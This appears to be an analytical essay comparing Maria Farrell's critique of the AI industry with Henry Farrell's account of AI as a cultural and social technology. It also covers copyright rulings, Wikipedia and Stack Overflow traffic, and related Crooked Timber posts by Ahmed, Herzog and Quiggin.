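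Wikipedia has seen a smaller fall. Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025) that human page views had dropped by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. Miller blamed generative AI and social media together and could not separate their effects. In April 2025, the foundation had also said that bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic but only 35% of page views, which supports White's point about the servers.

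A fall in visits harms the commons only if contributions also fall, as they did at Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs found that activity fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to it. The programmers presumably got their answers faster, but an answer given in a private chat isn't there for other people to find or for future models to learn from. Of all this evidence, the Stack Overflow study comes closest to showing the kind of enclosure that someone could describe using Farrell's ideas, because a shared resource shrank while a private one grew, even though nobody had to remove existing material.

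### What the courts have protected

American copyright law covers only part of this. It allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and one of the main tests is whether the copying harms the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on fair use grounds. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm. But he warned that such training would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works even if it copies no sentences from the originals.

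That idea, known as market dilution, is the closest the law has come to Farrell's complaint about livelihoods, but it is disputed. Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* argues that no court had ever endorsed the Copyright Office's version of the theory, and that training is a new use with a purpose quite different from that of the original books. A legal review quoted by Currier found that courts in 2025 were increasingly receptive to fair use when a company had acquired its data lawfully.

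Anthropic agreed to pay up to $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, as Waatea News (2025) reported, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. That is a little over $3,000 a title before legal fees. The philosopher Nigel Warburton, in *Will AI kill off the writer*, expects a share because several of his books were among the 440,000 or more titles involved, but he suspects that it will be the last money writers get from Silicon Valley. His pessimism is reasonable, since under Alsup's ruling a company that buys and scans one copy of each book, rather than pirating it, owes the authors nothing more.

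In September 2026 a federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in a narrower case. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* in The Rio Times (2026), the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use defence for training a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, its direct competitor. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use is still an open question.

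Even a complete victory for copyright owners would leave out many of the people discussed in this section. Wikipedia's editors have already licensed their work to everyone, and translators who lose commissions have no copyright in work they were never hired to do. For this reason, Parker and Goldenfein (2025) argue in *Labor not property* that money can be transferred from AI companies to artists without relying on property rights. Their approach suits Farrell's post better than a copyright claim does, because her complaint was about people's ability to earn a living.

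## How her account compares with Henry Farrell's and other Crooked Timber writers'

Henry Farrell, a political scientist who also contributes to Crooked Timber, has written far more about AI than Maria Farrell. He introduced the seminar she wrote her post for, and his own essay for it appeared two days before hers. Neither piece mentions the other, and his later papers on AI don't discuss her post. Hers can't have been a reply to his, because she says she wrote it six weeks before the British AI summit of early November 2023, and his essay is about a manifesto published that October.

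### An old religion

Henry Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, treats the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's manifesto as a religious creed. Andreessen used the words "we believe" 113 times and named the economist Friedrich Hayek as one of his patron saints. Hayek was an odd choice, because he had attacked an earlier version of the same faith, the movement around the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon two centuries ago, which he called the "religion of the engineers". Saint-Simon wanted a 21-member "Council of Newton" to direct human progress, as Henry Farrell recalls in *AI’s Big Rift is Like a Religious Schism* (2023). Saint-Simon's followers glorified the state, while Andreessen glorifies the market, but in both versions a small elite promises a splendid future and treats objectors as enemies of progress.

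Henry Farrell counters this with *Power and Progress*, a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They argue that new machinery enriches the people who work with it only if those people can organise and find allies, which they call "countervailing power". Employers already use AI to replace or monitor workers, and Acemoglu and Johnson say this is a political choice that societies could make differently.

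Maria Farrell attributes the founders' beliefs to their power and damaged characters, while Henry Farrell attributes them to a story they inherited, partly from science fiction, in which whatever makes them rich is also good for everyone. His explanation covers people hers can't, such as the many ordinary engineers whose attitudes, a commenter called Zamfir admitted, resembled the manifesto. These engineers aren't billionaires and presumably have a normal range of personalities.

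But a creed doesn't explain why believers drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Another commenter, Tom, quoted press reports that Andreessen had tried to stop his wealthy Californian town from allowing just over a hundred new homes in multifamily buildings. Tom called this "Technological progress for me but not for thee", close to the slogan that opened Maria Farrell's post two days later. Her charge of selfishness fits that case better than theology does. Henry Farrell has since given self-interest more weight. The subtitle of his later essay *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right* is about how hard it is to understand something when your business model depends on not understanding it.

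### What AI is

Maria Farrell describes AI only as a product with a sales pitch. Henry Farrell was trying to explain what it is by July 2023, when he wrote *Shoggoths amongst us* for Crooked Timber. The post discusses an internet joke that depicts a language model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, behind a friendly human face. He and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that markets and states are monsters of the same sort, and that people have lived with them for a long time.

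The full version, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Henry Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues), appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2025. It combines two ideas. A cultural technology, such as writing, print or internet search, lets people use what others have found out. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, coordinates huge numbers of strangers by reducing what they know and want to something simple enough to act on. A baker can act on the price of flour without knowing how the harvest went in every region. The reduction always loses something. Before 2008, for example, central banks relied on a few numbers and paid little attention to the trouble building up in housing.

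Training gives a large model a compressed, imperfect summary of an enormous collection of text. People can then rework that summary in ways that no library catalogue allows, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

Henry Farrell and colleagues reject the idea that a large model is an intelligent agent. An agent perceives a changing world, revises its beliefs about it and sets itself new goals. They wrote that a model has no conception of truth and falsity and simply generates text and images, and that making it bigger won't change this. In their view, people mistake chatbots for agents for the same reason they talk about markets and nations as if they were persons. They accept that some other kind of AI might become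 an agent one day.

The claim that models aren't agents has aged badly. Companies now sell models as agents, and Henry Farrell has reported that a senior Pentagon official wants staff to use AI agents to check their plans against the national defence strategy. But the comparison with bureaucracy doesn't depend on that claim. A civil servant is both an agent and part of a bureaucracy, and a model could be too.

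Henry Farrell has always allowed that AI is useful, a point Maria Farrell's account leaves out. In his March 2024 essay *The Map is Eating the Territory*, he teases critics on the left who call language models worthless but also fear they will take over the economy. They remind him of the old joke about a restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. He names nobody and admits that the two complaints don't strictly contradict each other, but Maria Farrell's post contains both. By 2026 he seems to have gone further. *AI as a social technology by Henry Farell*, a listener's notes on an Oxford talk, written from memory, lists among his beliefs that AI is "already a humungous deal".

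### Who benefits

*The Map is Eating the Territory* is also where Henry Farrell's views on money are closest to hers. He argues that search engines and language models both summarise, and that a good enough summary replaces the original. When he searched for a local restaurant on his phone, Google's "order online" button led to delivery companies such as DoorDash rather than the restaurant's own service, even if that service was practically free. A language model can cut a 50,000-word book to the 500 words a reader wants, and the reader may then not buy the book. He says the new conflict is between those who control "the means of summarization" and those who could lose their livelihoods to it.

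This explains why left-wing activists changed sides on copyright. Until about ten years earlier, they had sided with Google against Disney, because they and Google both wanted weaker copyright. Now they are more likely to side with authors, since the technology companies look like the greater monopolists.

Andreessen's firm told the US Copyright Office that copyright liability would kill AI models or badly hamper them. Henry Farrell thinks this is backwards, because a model needs a steady supply of good human work and becomes worthless if the people who produce it can't afford to continue. The loss is the same as in the argument about chatbots and Wikipedia, but he adds a reason for AI companies to care about it.

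He also says his argument fails if models can produce high-quality knowledge of their own. They now can in mathematics, but he is still mostly right about other fields, because no model can report what happened at a council meeting unless somebody attended or recorded it. The companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep journalism alive, but a weaker reason to pay for work that models can do and check by themselves.

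Maria Farrell names many more kinds of people who lose out from AI than Henry Farrell does. They include warehouse workers, patients whose records go to Palantir, women driven out of public life, and Black and brown people whom she says the industry's systems are "systematically crushing and killing". She gives no examples to support that last charge. Henry Farrell writes mainly about people who produce information or work in offices, and he says little about race or sex.

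Henry Farrell's own theory could help fill this gap. In *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Shalizi explain that developers train statistical models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations. People from groups that are small or rarely appear in the training data will therefore tend to get worse service. This mechanism explains some of the harm Maria Farrell describes, though she is the one who insists on asking who suffers it.

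The same paper uses the grain trade in 19th-century Chicago to explain why such people may struggle to complain. Dealers sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators could then mix good wheat with bad until the whole lot just qualified for a better grade, and keep the difference in price. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to explain how. Henry Farrell and Shalizi expect people harmed by AI systems to have the same trouble.

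### Whether to take superintelligence seriously

Both Farrells distrust talk of superintelligence. Maria thinks the founders use it to gain control while a cult of believers takes it literally. Henry calls it "crude and wrong" to suggest that anyone manufactured these hopes and fears on purpose, since many people sincerely hold them. In *AI as Social Technology*, he and Shalizi trace them to the science fiction and essays of Vernor Vinge, who wrote in the 1990s about a coming "Singularity", when machines would rapidly surpass human intelligence. Many of the people who built and funded today's AI already believed in the Singularity, so when language models turned out to be surprisingly good, they took the models for its first stage.

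Henry Farrell and colleagues agree with her that the story "actively distracts" from real problems. Survey experiments weaken this claim, since they found little sign of such distraction among ordinary people. But he and Shalizi describe a conversation with the kind of person those surveys don't reach. Shortly after Donald Trump's election to a second term, one of them asked somebody close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government, whether firing large numbers of experts would damage national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly everything, would arrive in 2026 and the jobs would have to go anyway. This is one unnamed person, and Henry Farrell and Shalizi say the cuts had many causes, but the anecdote is still better evidence for the distraction claim than anything in Maria Farrell's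 post.

The same paper discusses an objection to his whole approach from Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier. They argue that governments work badly because officials have limited attention and emotions that cloud their judgement. They say an AGI could do every task quickly and dispassionately, and treat similar cases alike, but accept that a state run this way might be inscrutable and bad for liberty. If they are right, the history of bureaucracies is a poor guide to AI, because AI will remove the human limits that made bureaucracies necessary.

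Henry Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials do more than carry out orders, and that much of their work is choosing between aims that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, had to both stimulate the economy and help unemployed people, and no calculation could settle how much of one to give up for the other. They add that old struggles would extend to an AI system. Chinese provincial officials already doctor their statistics to impress Beijing, and they could also doctor the documents that an AI reads.

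The point about aims is strong because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. But it shows only that AGI couldn't take the politics out of government. Human officials make such choices every day without a formula, and an AI might make them just as well. Who should have the authority to make them is a separate question. Henry Farrell and Shalizi also say that AI will continue to handle novel cases poorly. That prediction is less secure after 2026, although a computer-checkable proof is a much easier test than a benefits claim that no rule covers.

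Neither Farrell really examines whether an AI could escape human control. Henry leaves future agents to a separate debate, and he admits in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that his subject looks like "irrelevant froth" to anyone who expects humanity to be gone in a couple of decades. *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), a blog post that quotes Henry, reports that in August 2025 he granted that models had improved but took some comfort from the fact that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had begun to play down AGI. Altman's change of emphasis is weak evidence about the technology.

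### What to do, and whom to blame

Maria Farrell wants prosecutors, competition authorities and the people who grant security clearances to use powers they already have. Henry Farrell wants new institutions for AI, similar to the editors, peer review and libel law that print eventually got, and the deposit insurance and financial regulators that markets got. Those took long efforts by people inside and outside the trades. He also wants enough of the proceeds from AI to go to those who produce knowledge, though he says he doesn't know which system of intellectual property would achieve this. Her proposals are more useful to an official who wants to act soon, but his aim would still make sense if AI had different owners.

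They also differ over how change starts. She hopes one moderately powerful person will speak up and embolden others, while he puts his faith in organised groups. He tells people who only denounce AI online, "Don't moan, organize!" His best example is the 2023 strike in which Hollywood actors fought the studios over AI copies of themselves.

Henry Farrell's academic papers may understate blame. A reader of the *Science* article would learn that concentrated ownership might let some people take more than their share, but not that anyone had done anything wrong. Maria Farrell names Musk and Thiel and says what she thinks they have done. Some of this difference is due to genre, since he is much ruder elsewhere. In his seminar essay he calls the new religion "hopium", and in *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?*, published in the *Financial Times*, Wang and Henry Farrell (2026) wrote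 that the future increasingly looks like one "filled with deranged billionaires".

### Ahmed, Herzog and Quiggin

Three other Crooked Timber posts discuss related topics. None of them cites or responds to Maria Farrell, although one appeared in the same seminar the day after her post.

*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) is by Shazeda Ahmed, who had been studying with colleagues at Princeton how the field of AI safety grew. It describes four features that hold the field together: online communities and career advice, forecasting, technical research, and competitions with prize pools of up to $1 million. Many newcomers don't share the field's founding interest in the far future, but they pass through institutions built by people who do. Ahmed worries that one way of thinking about safety will crowd out others, and that known problems such as discrimination in hiring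 will lose urgency. She cites Henry Farrell's work with Abraham Newman on how states use economic networks as weapons.

Ahmed's post supplies much of what Maria Farrell's account of extinction talk lacks by showing how jobs and money can spread an idea without anyone being a cynic or a fanatic. But Ahmed says AI safety looks "hundreds of years" ahead, which misdescribes many people in the field, as does Maria Farrell's use of "longtermism". A commenter, SusanC, predicted that the field's character would soon change as newcomers outnumbered the old guard.

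Herzog (2026), in *The essay isn't dead*, is more cheerful about her own students. She set essays for a small master's class and received 22, none of them written by AI as far as she could tell. A commenter, oldster, suspected that most of the students had used it skilfully, and suggested an anonymous survey. Herzog fears that small classes with a human teacher will become a privilege, while everyone else gets AI tutors and multiple-choice tests. She suggests a tax on AI investment, perhaps 20%, to pay for training teachers, because teachers taught the people who wrote the training data to read and write. Maria Farrell would probably recognise this division between the few and the many, though Herzog blames governments looking for savings more than anyone's character.

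John Quiggin also discusses Andreessen in *The red flag (not that one)*, posted in November 2026. Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with the Victorian laws that made a man with a red flag walk ahead of motor vehicles. Quiggin answers that the laws were aimed at steam traction engines, and that the flag requirement had gone by 1878, before anyone had built a petrol car. Britain came closer to what Andreessen wants in 1931, when it abolished speed limits for cars. In 1934, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists, at a time when barely a tenth of households owned a car. Britain introduced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas the next year, this time with serious enforcement, and deaths fell by more than 10% in the limit's first year.

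Quiggin concludes that AI will probably become as essential as cars, and that regulators should listen to people harmed by technologies they didn't choose. He shares that concern with Maria Farrell, but he expects society to keep the technology and make it safer, as Britain did with cars. That approach worked for cars because officials could count road deaths each year and see whether a new rule had helped. It would be harder to apply to lost commissions or biased decisions, which nobody counts in the same way, and it wouldn't help with a first accident too big to recover from.
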